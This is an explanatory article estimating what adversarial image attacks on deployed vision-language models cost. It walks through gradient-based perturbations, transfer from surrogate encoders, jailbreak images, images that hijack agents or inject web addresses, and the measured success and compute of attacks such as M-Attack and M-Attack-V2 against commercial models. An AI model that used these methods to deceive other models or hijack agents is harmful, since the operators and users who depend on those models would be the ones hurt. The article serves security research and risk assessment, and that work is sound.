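# The cost of adversarial attacks on deployed vision-language models, and who can mount them

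## How image attacks work and what an attacker pays for

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. Chatbots that accept photographs use VLMs, as do programs that operate a computer from screenshots. An adversarial attack on a VLM uses an image designed to make the model misread it or act against its operator's wishes. Often the image has been altered too faintly for a person to notice. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* traces the idea to 2014, when researchers found that they could control the output of image classifiers with pixel changes invisible to people.

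A successful attack in the laboratory is weak evidence about who could repeat it against a deployed product. The cost of an attack depends on how the model processes an image, and even more on how much of the model the attacker can inspect.

### The path of an image

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write a typical VLM as three functions, one inside the other:

y = L(M(f(I)), T)

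Here, I is the image, T the text prompt and y the answer. The vision encoder f cuts the image into patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch's content. The projector M converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for text. The language model L then writes the answer.

In Qwen3-VL, an open model, the projector is a small two-layer network. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it compresses each 2×2 block of visual features into one visual token (a token is a language model's unit of input, about the size of a short word). The visual tokens then become part of the language model's context. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the older Qwen 2.5 VL also places patch vectors in the context like the embedding of any other token. Models trained on text and images together from the start still have an encoder in front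 of the language model. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the same route in Qwen3.5.

Every step from pixels to answer is ordinary arithmetic, so anyone who has a copy of the model can work backwards from the answer to compute a gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would push the answer in the desired direction. NVIDIA demonstrated this on PaliGemma 2, a small open VLM, with a photograph of a red traffic light and the question whether to stop or go. After 4 gradient steps, "stop" still scored higher than "go", by 13.1 to 11.8. By step 8 "go" was ahead, and at step 20 it led by 13.7 to 5.6. The same procedure could make the model answer "eject", a word that no designer of a driving system would have planned for. Twenty steps on a model of this size cost almost nothing, but NVIDIA had the complete model.

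### The perturbation and its budget

The perturbation, δ, is the change an attacker adds to an image. Researchers usually cap it with a perturbation budget, ε, the most that any pixel value may change. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) sets ε at 16/255, a common choice.

A pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. (Dividing by 255 only rescales them to run from 0 to 1.) This limit lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 16, about 6% of the full range, as long as it stays between 0 and 255. In an orange pixel with the values 200, 120 and 60, for example, the attacker can move red anywhere from 184 to 216, green from 104 to 136 and blue from 44 to 76. These shifts are small, but an image of 224×224 pixels, the size that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy attack, has 150,528 such values, and the attacker chooses all of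 them together.

A smaller ε makes the attack much harder. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested PRAFAttack, an iterative attack, which improves a single image over many gradient steps. Its attack success rate (ASR, the share of attempts that count as successful under a stated test) was 61.6% at ε = 16/255 and 22.5% at ε = 8/255. A success rate therefore means little without its ε. Attacks with the same ε can also differ in how they apply it. Zhang and colleagues treat ε as an average over the image and give more of it to the regions that matter for the description, so some pixels may change by more than ε.

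All of this assumes the attacker controls the whole image file. An attacker who buys a banner advertisement controls only a small part of the screenshot that a computer-operating agent processes, but can change those pixels as much as they like.

### What deployment adds

A customer of a commercial VLM cannot run NVIDIA's experiment on it, because the interface returns text but not gradients. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines the usual terms for these levels of access. An attack is white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or none beyond the ability to send queries. Here, queries are paid or rate-limited requests to the victim, the model under attack. Gray-box attacks lie in between. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), for instance, assumes full access to the victim's vision encoder, on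 the grounds that many competitive VLMs are public. That assumption is fair for a product built on a known open model, but not for the closed models of the large American companies.

Some interfaces return token probabilities as well as text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, supplied the probabilities of the leading candidate tokens on request. An attacker can use these probabilities to tell whether a small change to an image helped, even when the wording of the answer stays the same, but must rely on the text alone at the other 77% of endpoints.

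OpenAI and Anthropic also shrink large images before the model gets them. OpenAI reduces a 2048×2048 image to 1600×1600 for GPT-6 Astra at the "high" detail setting, and Anthropic shrinks images with a side longer than 1,568 or 2,576 pixels, depending on the model. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, which can weaken or erase a perturbation tuned to exact pixel values. Many published tests use 224×224 images, which are far below these limits and so are not shrunk. OpenAI does not enlarge small images either.

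Rate limits make attacks that need many queries take longer. OpenAI counts images toward a customer's per-minute token limit, and a 1024×1024 image uses 1,229 tokens on its recent models.

An attacker who prepares images months ahead also risks the target model changing before they are used, a risk that laboratory tests do not include. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers often modify the models behind their endpoints without notice, and that users have no guarantee a model will stay the same. The earlier study by Chauvin and Le Merrer's group monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none, and 34 of the 37 changes affected models with public weights. The monitoring used a one-letter text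 prompt, so it cannot show whether any of these changes would have stopped an adversarial image from working.

### Surrogates, and why an attack can carry over

An attacker who can't get gradients from the victim model computes them on a surrogate, an openly available model that stands in for it. This is called a transfer attack. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy distinguish pure transfer, in which the attacker doesn't query the victim before the final attempt, from query-assisted transfer, in which the attacker uses a limited number of the victim's answers to guide the work on the surrogates.

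Shahgir and colleagues give the standard objective. Take a source image x_s, a target image x_t and M surrogate encoders E_1 to E_M, and look for the perturbation that maximises

(1/M) × Σ sim(E_i(x_s + δ), E_i(x_t)), with no value of δ larger than ε

where sim measures how similar two representations are. In words: change the photograph of a dog, within the budget, until several encoders at once represent it much as they represent a photograph of a car. The hope is that the victim's encoder will do so too.

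*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that attacks transfer between models because networks that learn from similar data with similar objectives end up computing similar functions from input to output, even if their internals differ. Starting from the same weights probably helps too. The developers of Qwen3-VL, for example, started its encoder from the public weights of SigLIP-2. Transfer also works on current closed models. In the main test by Shahgir and colleagues, PRAFAttack with five surrogates succeeded on 31.9% of image pairs against GPT-6.1 Sol, 45.5% against Gemini 4 Argon and 69.1% against Claude Opus 5.5.

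Many of these attacks still fail. Zhang and colleagues observe that this can happen at two points: the perturbation may not alter the output of the victim's encoder, or the altered output may not change the answer after passing through the projector and the language model. They compared which image patches different models rely on, taking the most important 20% for each model and dividing the number of patches that two models share by the number that either one picks. The overlap ranged from 0.095 to 0.156 between the encoders SigLIP and CLIP, and between CLIP and the VLM LLaVA. Two random choices would score about 0.11. A perturbation concentrated on patches where the surrogate is sensitive may therefore fall where the victim is barely sensitive.

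The choice of surrogate also affects how well an attack transfers, and a larger or newer surrogate is not always better. *VEAttack* (2025) used the encoders of two large VLMs, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, as surrogates, and the attacks transferred poorly to other models. The paper's explanation is that developers had adapted these encoders so heavily that their feature spaces differed greatly from those of other encoders.

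Transfer is harder still when the aim is a jailbreak, an answer the model should refuse to give. Gupta and colleagues explain this with two toy networks that compute the same function, except that the second stores its internal representation in rotated form. A change to the input harms both networks equally, but a change to the first network's internal representation carries over only if the rotation happens to line up. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the transferred effect is equally likely to point the right or wrong way, and its average size is about √(2/(πH)) of the original. At H = 4,096, the width of the language model in Qwen3.5-9B, that is roughly 1.2%.

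Gupta and colleagues argue that, to the language model, an image is closer to a change in internal representation than to a change in input, because it arrives as vectors rather than words. Real VLMs are not random rotations of one another, so the 1.2% is a limiting case rather than a forecast. The experiments still support the direction of the argument, since image jailbreaks transferred only between VLMs whose representations after the projector were closely aligned. Getting a model to misdescribe an image requires less alignment, because the two encoders only need to agree roughly on what a car, for example, looks like.

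### What the attacker may want

The cost of an attack depends partly on its goal. The easiest goal is to make the model give any wrong description, which researchers call an untargeted attack. A targeted attack has to produce a description the attacker chose, such as "go" for a red light. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) adds two further categories, jailbreaks and attacks on control, in which the image carries an instruction that the model follows instead of its operator's. Readable text in the image can sometimes achieve this without any pixel optimisation. NIST also lists attacks on availability, including "energy-latency" attacks, which need only query access and aim to make the system slower and more expensive to run.

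Jain and colleagues tabulate 65 studies, including some on attacks on training. Of these, 20 concern wrong outputs, 21 concern jailbreaks and 14 concern control. Thirty-six of the 65 assume the attacker has only black-box access.

The goal also determines who has to receive the image. A person who wants a forbidden answer can upload the picture to their own account. A person who wants to hijack someone else's shopping agent must first get the picture onto a page the agent will visit. Some users of these methods are defenders. Shahgir and colleagues have in mind website owners who want to stop automated scraping and people who want to protect their photographs from facial recognition. These defenders face much the same computing costs as attackers.

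### The bill

Computing costs cover gradient steps on the surrogates, or training a generator, a network that then produces perturbations for new images. The attacker pays for queries at the victim model's rates, and OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* puts a 1024×1024 image at about half a cent, excluding the price of the answer. Expertise is the labour of someone who can choose surrogates and get research code to run. Delivery is whatever it takes to get the image to the right model, from a free account to an advertising slot.

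Even an attacker with idle or borrowed hardware needs time to develop an attack. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) reports 10.3 hours of optimisation against the open model InstructBLIP and 19.4 hours against LLaVA. Running the finished attack took 0.91 seconds per sample on InstructBLIP and 6.35 seconds on LLaVA.

That gap between hours and seconds is the difference between a fixed cost, which the attacker pays once, and a marginal cost, which comes again with every image. Together with the success rate they give the figure that matters most for comparing attacks:

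cost per success = (fixed cost / number of images + marginal cost) / success rate

In a hypothetical example, an attacker spends $600 on preparation and $0.50 on each image, and one image in four works. Making 200 images costs $700 and yields 50 that work, so each success costs $14. The cost per success is $242 for 10 images and $2.24 for 10,000. If another $400 of preparation raises the success rate to 40%, the cost per success falls to $1.50 for 10,000 images but rises to about $251 for 10. The extra preparation therefore saves money only for an attacker who makes enough images to spread out its cost.

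The formula assumes that the attacker can replace an image that fails. A spammer can, since any product photograph that gets past the filter will do. An attacker who must alter one particular photograph can try a different perturbation, but if the photograph itself is hard to attack, that may fail too.

It also assumes that the attacker can tell which images worked. An attacker with an account on the victim model can check with one more query per image, which should be counted in the marginal cost. If the model is part of another company's product, the attacker may never see its output, and would then have to send every image, including the ones that fail. At a 25% success rate, eight independent attempts give a 90% chance that at least one works. Attempts against the same model are rarely independent, so the true chance is probably lower, and each failed image is another one the product's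 operator might notice.

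## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

Because the cost per success depends on the success rate, a stricter test of success makes the same attack more expensive on paper, although the attacker does exactly the same work. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured this effect on their own attack, VISTA, which uses a model's answers to choose which regions of an image to alter. They ran a targeted attack with 100 images and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for similarity to the intended description. They then counted the successes at four thresholds:

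| Score needed | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

If each image costs $1 to make and send, a successful attack on GPT-5 costs $1.03 on average at the lowest threshold and $3.57 at the highest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cost rises from $1.43 to $14.29. The paper's abstract reports the 97% success rate against GPT-5 at the lowest threshold.

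### Comparing descriptions

Similarity scores are the usual test for targeted attacks. The victim model describes both the attacked image and the target image, and a judge, usually another language model, rates how close the two descriptions are. Since both descriptions come from the victim model, an attack can still succeed if that model describes the target image vaguely.

Shahgir and colleagues publish the full instructions for their test. The victim model must describe each image in one sentence of at most 20 words, and the judge must ignore differences in phrasing and fine detail. A score of 0.8 or 0.9 means the descriptions have the same subject and are closely related. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the subject is the same but details are missing, and between 0.3 and 0.5, the descriptions share only a general theme. They count an attack as successful at 0.5 or above.

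On this scale, a threshold of 0.3 would accept answers that match the target's theme but not its subject. If the target is a sailing boat on a lake, "ducks swimming on a lake" might pass at 0.3 but should fail at 0.5.

One argument for the lower threshold, 0.3, is that it is close to what people call a match when they have to say yes or no, at least with this judge. Three annotators, who did not know the scores, looked at 300 answers to images from a version of VISTA that never queries the victim. They decided by majority whether each answer matched the intended content, and accepted 77.7% of them. The 0.3 threshold accepted 79.3% and agreed with the annotators on 93.7% of the answers. Using four versions of the request "describe this image" moved the rates by at most three points.

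The main alternative is keyword matching, in which researchers assign three keywords to each target image beforehand and GPT-4o checks which of them the victim model's description mentions or implies. In VISTA's results on GPT-5, 91% of the descriptions matched at least one keyword, 39% at least two and 22% all three. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 78%, 28% and 13%.

The number of keywords an attacker needs depends on the goal. A spammer needs one, because the filter only has to identify the image as something harmless. An attacker who wants a shopping agent to identify the image as a particular product from a particular brand needs all three, and pays about four times as much per success on GPT-5 and six times as much on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

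The choice of test can change which attack looks best. On GPT-5, VISTA and the older M-Attack were effectively tied at a similarity threshold of 0.3, with success rates of 97% and 96% on 100 images. But M-Attack got at least two keywords right for 63% of the images, against 39% for VISTA. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, VISTA was far ahead on every measure, and got at least two keywords right for 28% of the images, against 4% for M-Attack. An attacker who cares about detail would therefore want M-Attack for GPT-5 and VISTA for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but couldn't tell this from the similarity scores alone.

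### The same images under two judges

Even with a fixed threshold, whether an attack counts as successful can depend on the judge, because some judges give higher scores than others. Shahgir and colleagues used the open model Qwen3.8-27B as their judge, then had GPT-6.1 Terra score the same 36,000 pairs of descriptions. The two judges ranked the pairs similarly (correlation 0.937, where 1 is perfect agreement), but GPT-6.1 Terra's scores were 0.116 higher on average.

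That difference was enough to raise the success rate of PRAFAttack with five surrogates, averaged over six open VLMs, from 72.6% of image pairs under the first judge to 82.4% under the second, both at the 0.5 threshold. On photographs from ObjectNet, a separate and harder image collection, the rate rose from 53.6% to 68.6%. A small shift in scores has this effect when many answers score near the threshold. For example, a pair that gets 0.45 from the first judge fails, but with an extra 0.116 it passes.

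The two judges' scores differ by more than the improvement the paper measured. SPARK, a trained generator that gives PRAFAttack a better starting point, raised the attack's success rate from 72.6% to 76.2% under the first judge and from 82.4% to 85.3% under the second. Comparing the attack with and without SPARK is sound because each judge scored both versions. Two papers may use different judges, so a difference between their success rates may not reflect a difference between their attacks.

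The VISTA and SPARK results come from tests with different thresholds, description lengths, images and victim models. Even at a common threshold of 0.5, they rank the developers' models in opposite orders. VISTA did best on OpenAI's model (69%) and worst on Anthropic's (31%), with Google's in between, while PRAFAttack did best on Anthropic's and worst on OpenAI's. Because the attack and the test changed along with the models, these results can't show whether OpenAI's newer models are harder to fool and Anthropic's easier.

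### Changing an answer and choosing it

Some attackers need the model to produce particular words, such as a web address for the user to click. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tested how often an altered image achieves this and how often it only disturbs the answer. They chose seven phrases, including a web address, an advertisement and a false contact address. For each phrase, they optimised an image that pushed a group of small open VLMs towards the phrase whatever the user asked. They then used a ready-made generator to turn that image into a perturbation (ε = 16/255) for seven ordinary photographs and screenshots.

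Four open models, all of which had also served as surrogates, answered 15 harmless questions about each picture. This produced 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the clean image and one to the altered image. The success rate depends almost entirely on what one counts:

| What counts as success | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording of the answer changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| A judge model found the answer substantially different | 46.6% |
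| The answer contained anything related to the phrase | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The answer contained the phrase or a close equivalent | 0.287% (19 pairs) |
| The answer contained the phrase almost word for word | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

For the same images and total spending, getting a model to deliver the attacker's phrase costs about 2,200 times as much per success as disturbing its answer. Both exact hits put the web address in a description of a screenshot of computer code, where an address would fit. Near misses also fit their images. When the phrase asked for the user's card number, a model describing an altered shipping bill mentioned an "account number" that it had not mentioned for the clean version.

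The 66.4% average also needs careful interpretation because it depends mostly on how many of the pairs came from BLIP-2, one of the four models. BLIP-2 did not change its answer in any of its 2,205 pairs, while the other three models changed theirs in 98.6% to 100%. Without BLIP-2, the rate would be above 99%. BLIP-2 compresses each image into 32 tokens before passing it to the language model, and Liu and Lao suspect that this may filter out the perturbation. They have not run the experiment that would distinguish this explanation from others, such as a fault in the generator step.

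Pixel changes can also succeed far more often than 0.030% of the time. In *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had full access to four open models and optimised each image directly for the model, the question and the text they wanted. Across 500 combinations of prompt, image and desired output, they forced that output in 90.25% of cases on average. VisInject's lower rate is probably due to its generator, which was not trained to preserve exact wording. The generator makes new images with very little computation but loses most of the attacker's intended message.

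Neither experiment measures the risk to closed commercial models. Liu and Lao uploaded one of their most successful images to GPT-4o by hand. The output mentioned the distortion and contained a correct transcription of the code, but not the web address. One trial is too few to estimate a success rate. Their check of the judge is also weaker than it sounds, because the paper's "human labeller" is Claude Opus 4.7. This hardly affects the strictest count, which anyone can check by searching the answers for the phrase.

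### Jailbreaks and the models they were made on

Jailbreaks need another test. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) worked with more than 40 open VLMs, looking for images that would jailbreak models other than the ones used to make them. They wanted each image to work for many different requests. Claude 3 Opus judged whether the answers were both harmful and useful to the person asking. This test is demanding because a model that stops refusing but produces nonsense does not count as jailbroken.

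Every image worked on the model it was made for, usually within 500 gradient steps. None worked on an unrelated model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no others.

Attacks transferred only between models that were nearly copies of each other. When two models had the same starting weights and one had extra training data, an image made for one raised the other's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The model the image was made for reached about 87.5%. Attacking eight near-copies of a victim together brought most victims' scores close to the maximum, but a model that had gone through an additional training stage still resisted. A company that lightly retrains a public model is therefore more exposed than one whose model isn't closely related to any public model.

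Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may give an attacker too much freedom. Their 512×512 images had 786,432 adjustable values, which could be enough to jailbreak eight models without exploiting a weakness that a ninth shares. They acknowledge that transferable jailbreaks may exist and that they lacked the resources to try more sophisticated methods.

Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) tried another method in *Seeing No Evil*. They optimised images on Qwen-VL alone, with a larger budget of ε = 32/255, so that the model would pay less attention to its safety instructions. They then sent the images to three commercial models. Averaged over four sets of harmful requests, the attack succeeded on 17.0% of attempts against GPT-4o, 29.6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% against Gemini 1.5 Pro.

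These results do not strictly contradict the earlier study. The attack and the target models are different, and GPT-4 judged only whether an answer was unsafe, not whether it was also useful. A rate of 17% to 35% is also well short of reliable transfer. Still, images made on a single unrelated model did surprisingly well, and there are reasons to be wary of the figures. The main text of the paper gives 52.0%, 39.6% and 54.8% for what appears to be the same experiment. Light JPEG compression cut the attack's success on Qwen-VL itself from 92% to 6%, which makes it an unlikely candidate for transfer to a commercial service. Li and colleagues also list black-box attacks as future work.

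Their appendix compares the attack with an older one, which scored between 5.9% and 11.6%. An unaltered image would be a better comparison, since models sometimes comply without any attack. Wang and colleagues did include this control. With unaltered images, the open model LLaVA gave answers that counted as jailbreaks for 42.77% of the requests in one standard set. The attack raised this to 99.23%, so it caused only about 56 of every 99 successes. Qwen2-VL started at 1.73%, and the attack caused nearly all of its successes. In one of the paper's hijacking tests, Phi3 met the criterion for success 81.37% of the time with an unaltered image.

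Image jailbreaks of closed models are therefore possible, but nobody can yet reliably estimate their cost. However, several groups have measured how well attacks that only change how a model describes an image transfer to commercial models.

### Sample size and victim version

VISTA reports success rates from 100 image pairs for each victim model. M-Attack succeeded on 9 of 100 images against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.8% to 16.2%. The cost per success could therefore be 6 to 21 times the cost of attacking one image. VISTA's 97% success rate on GPT-5 has an interval of 91.5% to 99.0%, which barely affects the cost. Small samples therefore make cost estimates least certain for the best-defended models, where a good estimate would be most useful.

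Shahgir and colleagues used 1,000 pairs in each test set, which narrows the margin of error to about three percentage points either way. But that margin only accounts for random sampling within one collection of images. When the group switched from ImageNet to ObjectNet photographs, PRAFAttack's success rate against GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 31.9% to 16.4%, and the cost per success nearly doubled.

A new version of the victim model can have a similar effect. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports results for one attack, SGA, against four small OpenAI models. The attack succeeded about 69% of the time on both GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini, but only 32.9% of the time on GPT-5 Nano and 47.4% on GPT-5 Mini. The task was only to decide whether an image and a caption matched, and an attack can change that answer much more easily than a full description. The attack altered the captions as well as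 the images, so some answers counted as errors may have been correct.

Settings seem to matter less, though there is little evidence. The version of VISTA that never queries the victim succeeded on 64% of images against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in normal mode and on 60% with extended thinking.

Before using a published success rate in a cost estimate, a reader should be able to answer these questions:

1. What did the model have to do for an attempt to count, and how often does it do that with an unaltered image?
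2. Who or what judged the answers, and did people check a sample of the judgements?
3. Where was the threshold, and how far does the rate fall at a stricter one?
4. How many images did the researchers test, and from which collection?
5. Which version of the victim did they attack, and is it the one now in use?

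## The computing cost of iterative attacks

The most successful published attacks on closed VLMs are iterative and run hundreds of gradient steps on every image, but the computing is cheap. If a graphics processor (GPU) rents for $2 an hour, a current attack costs about 6 cents per image and 19 cents per success against GPT-6.1 Sol. Attacks have improved greatly since 2023, and much of the improvement came from using the surrogates better, which took little extra computing.

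### Projected gradient descent

Nearly all of these attacks use some version of projected gradient descent to make the surrogate encoders represent the image like the target. The attacker computes the gradient of the similarity, moves each pixel value a small, fixed distance in the better direction, pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and starts again. In symbols, each step is

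δ ← clip(δ + η × sign(∇S), −ε, ε)

S is the average similarity over the encoders, ∇S is its gradient, and η is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each value. Clipping returns the perturbation to the permitted range, which is the "projection" in the method's name.

Suppose a red value started at 200 and has reached its upper limit of 216. If the gradient points towards more red, the next step raises the value to 217 and clipping returns it to 216. When each step moves a value by one unit, any value can reach its limit in 16 steps. The hundreds of later steps hardly enlarge the perturbation. They change which values go up and which go down, until the pattern works on all the encoders at once.

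### Work per image

Every step needs a forward pass through each encoder to measure the similarity and a backward pass to get the gradient. Many attacks do this on a crop, a randomly chosen part of the image enlarged to full size, and some use several crops per step. The work per image is therefore roughly

steps × crops per step × (forward pass + backward pass, summed over the encoders)

The usual unit is the TFLOP, a trillion arithmetic operations. Shahgir and colleagues estimate that a forward pass through their three surrogate encoders takes about 0.090 TFLOPs and a backward pass about the same. In training, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it also produces gradients for the network's weights, which an attacker doesn't need. With 300 steps and one crop per step, the formula gives 300 × 0.18 = 54 TFLOPs. The paper reports 57.0 TFLOPs for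 PRAFAttack and 56.1 for a similar attack, MPCAttack, so passes through the encoders account for nearly all the computation.

Encoders differ so much in size that their number is a poor predictor of how much computation an attack needs. PRAFAttack with five encoders takes 893.3 TFLOPs per image, almost 16 times as much as with three. The larger set includes a "giant" version of CLIP, a family of open encoders trained to match images with captions.

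This extra work raises the attacker's average success rate on six open VLMs from 61.6% to 72.6%, but it also raises the compute per success from 93 to 1,230 TFLOPs. Doubling the number of steps with the three small encoders raises the success rate to 66.8% and takes only about 171 TFLOPs per success. An attacker targeting a closed model may still prefer the larger set of encoders, since all of the paper's results on closed models come from it.

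### From AttackVLM to M-Attack

AttackVLM (2023) was the first targeted transfer attack on VLMs, according to *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). It showed that matching the attacked image to a target image works better than matching it to a target text, and later attacks also matched to images. AttackVLM has been less successful against newer models. In tests reported in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), its transfer version succeeded on at most 3% of images against GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

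Later in 2023, another group attacked Bard, then Google's chatbot. Their method, SSA-CWA, used several surrogates and looked for perturbations that would still work if the model were slightly different. It succeeded on 22% of images, and Bard rejected another 5%. Against the three current models, it succeeds on 11% to 17%. It is also by far the slowest attack that Zhao and colleagues timed, at 546 seconds per image on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. M-Attack, which came out in 2025 and works much better, took 22 seconds.

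Li and colleagues designed M-Attack after examining why earlier attacks failed. The failed perturbations looked like uniform noise, without recognisable parts of the target, and around 20% of the victim models' answers contained vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract". M-Attack therefore takes a new random crop of the image at every step and matches it to the target. Because the crop can come from anywhere, details of the target build up in many overlapping parts of the image.

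M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 95% of 100 images at a similarity threshold of 0.3, compared with 9% for the Bard attack and 2% for AttackVLM. Its success rate was 78% on Gemini 2.0 but 29% on Claude 3.5. In a test with 1,000 images, its success rate on GPT-4o was 87% at the 0.3 threshold and 61% at 0.5.

Cropping takes almost no computing, but it accounted for most of the improvement in transfer. Without it, the attacked image came closer to the target in the surrogates' representations but transferred worst to the commercial models, because the perturbation had overfitted to peculiarities of the surrogates that the commercial models did not share. More computing does not help an attacker much if it only increases this overfitting.

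Using fewer encoders can also make an attack less successful. M-Attack uses three versions of CLIP. Leaving out the one with the smallest patches lowered its success rate on GPT-4o from 95% to 66%, and leaving out the one with the largest patches lowered it on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%. Adding 200 steps to the usual 300 improved the results on Gemini and Claude by about 10%.

### Matching patches as well as whole images

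M-Attack compares one summary vector per crop with one summary vector for the target. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* that this neglects the detail in individual patch vectors. Their FOA-Attack groups each image's patch vectors into a few clusters, then uses optimal transport to look for the pairing of clusters that requires the least total change. During the attack, it also shifts weight towards encoders on which progress is slow, so that the easiest encoder does not dominate.

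FOA-Attack's small improvement over M-Attack required much more computing time. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the two attacks on 1,000 image pairs, counting successes at the 0.5 threshold. On A100 data-centre GPUs, M-Attack took 105 seconds per image and FOA-Attack took 245. Against GPT-5.4, M-Attack had a success rate of 23.0% and FOA-Attack 27.6%. The time per success therefore almost doubled, from 458 seconds with M-Attack to 889 with FOA-Attack.

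### Why random crops give unrelated gradients

Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack's random crops produce nearly unrelated gradients from one step to the next, even though successive crops often share most of their pixels. The similarity between successive gradients was close to zero, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Much of each step's work therefore went into changes that the next step did not reinforce.

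Gradients differ between crops partly because the CLIP encoders used here are vision transformers, which place their patches on a fixed grid. If a crop moves by a few pixels, every patch contains slightly different pixels. Each patch also influences the representation of all the others, so the differences spread through the whole network. The resulting gradient has sharp peaks at particular pixels, and a small shift in the crop is enough to move these peaks. Even with the same target, the similarity between two crops' gradients fell below 0.1 once the crops overlapped by less than 80% of their combined area. ResNet-50, an older kind of network that does not use such patches, gave much more consistent gradients.

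The other part comes from the target image. M-Attack also crops this image at random, so the goal of the optimization changes at every step. If the target shows a dog on a beach, one crop may contain the dog's head and the next mostly sand.

Averaging the gradients of several crops in the same step helps because the crops disagree in different ways. Zhao and colleagues treat each gradient as the sum of a direction that all crops share and a part specific to the crop. When K gradients are averaged, the shared direction remains and the specific parts largely cancel out. The variance of the average is at most

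σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × ρ × σ²

where σ² is the variance for a single crop and ρ the average correlation between the specific parts. If ρ were 0.1, ten crops would leave at most 19% of the variance and a hundred crops 11%. Most of the benefit would come from the first ten crops, while the cost would keep growing in proportion to their number.

### M-Attack-V2

Zhao and colleagues built M-Attack-V2 on this analysis. Each step averages over ten crops of the attacked image. The target changes only slightly between steps, and the attack also uses two similar photographs from a public collection as extra targets. It reuses gradients from earlier steps, which requires no further passes through the encoders.

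The main test used 100 image pairs, 300 steps and a threshold of 0.3:

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA (the Bard attack) | 11% | 12% | 17% |
| M-Attack | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| FOA-Attack | 44% | 45% | 87% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60% | 61% | 97% |

These rates use the lenient threshold. The answers matched all of the target's keywords for only 20% of the images on GPT-6 Astra, 16% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. An attacker who needs every keyword to match spends about three to four times as much per success on the OpenAI models and twice as much on Claude.

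The rates for the OpenAI models are also uncertain. In other tables of the paper, what appears to be the same attack succeeds on 68% of images against GPT-6 Astra and 64% against GPT-6.1 Sol. For the smaller GPT-6 Luna, the figures range from 58% to 76%. A repeat with 1,000 pairs gave 53% for Astra and 52% for Sol, which are better numbers for a cost estimate. No earlier attack exceeded 36% on any of the three OpenAI models in that larger test, so the improvement over earlier attacks is well supported.

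Removing the averaging over crops lowered the success rate from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna. Using more than ten crops helps somewhat. Going from 5 to 40 crops raised the rate from 62% to 70% on Astra and from 60% to 70% on Sol, but required eight times as many passes. There was no consistent trend on Luna.

An attacker can also use the extra computing to make the perturbation fainter. At ε = 8/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% of images against GPT-6 Astra and 51% against GPT-6.1 Sol, slightly more than M-Attack did at ε = 16/255. Participants who knew that some images had been altered identified 42% of the altered ones at ε = 16/255 and 27% at ε = 8/255. At ε = 4/255, however, even M-Attack-V2 succeeded on no more than 20% of images against the OpenAI models.

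### What a step costs

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of steps. With 100 steps, M-Attack-V2 did better than M-Attack with 500 on all six commercial models they attacked. The two methods' steps take different amounts of computation, so the saving is not fivefold.

The formula for work per step in the paper's runtime appendix counts a forward pass as one unit, a backward pass as two, and each additional target as one. M-Attack, with one crop and no additional targets, needs 3 units per encoder. M-Attack-V2, with ten crops and two additional targets, needs 10 × (3 + 2) = 50. At these rates, 100 steps of M-Attack-V2 take 5,000 units and 500 steps of M-Attack take 1,500, so M-Attack-V2 gets better results in fewer steps but uses more than three times the computation. The comparison doesn't test M-Attack with the same amount of work, which would be about 1,700 steps.

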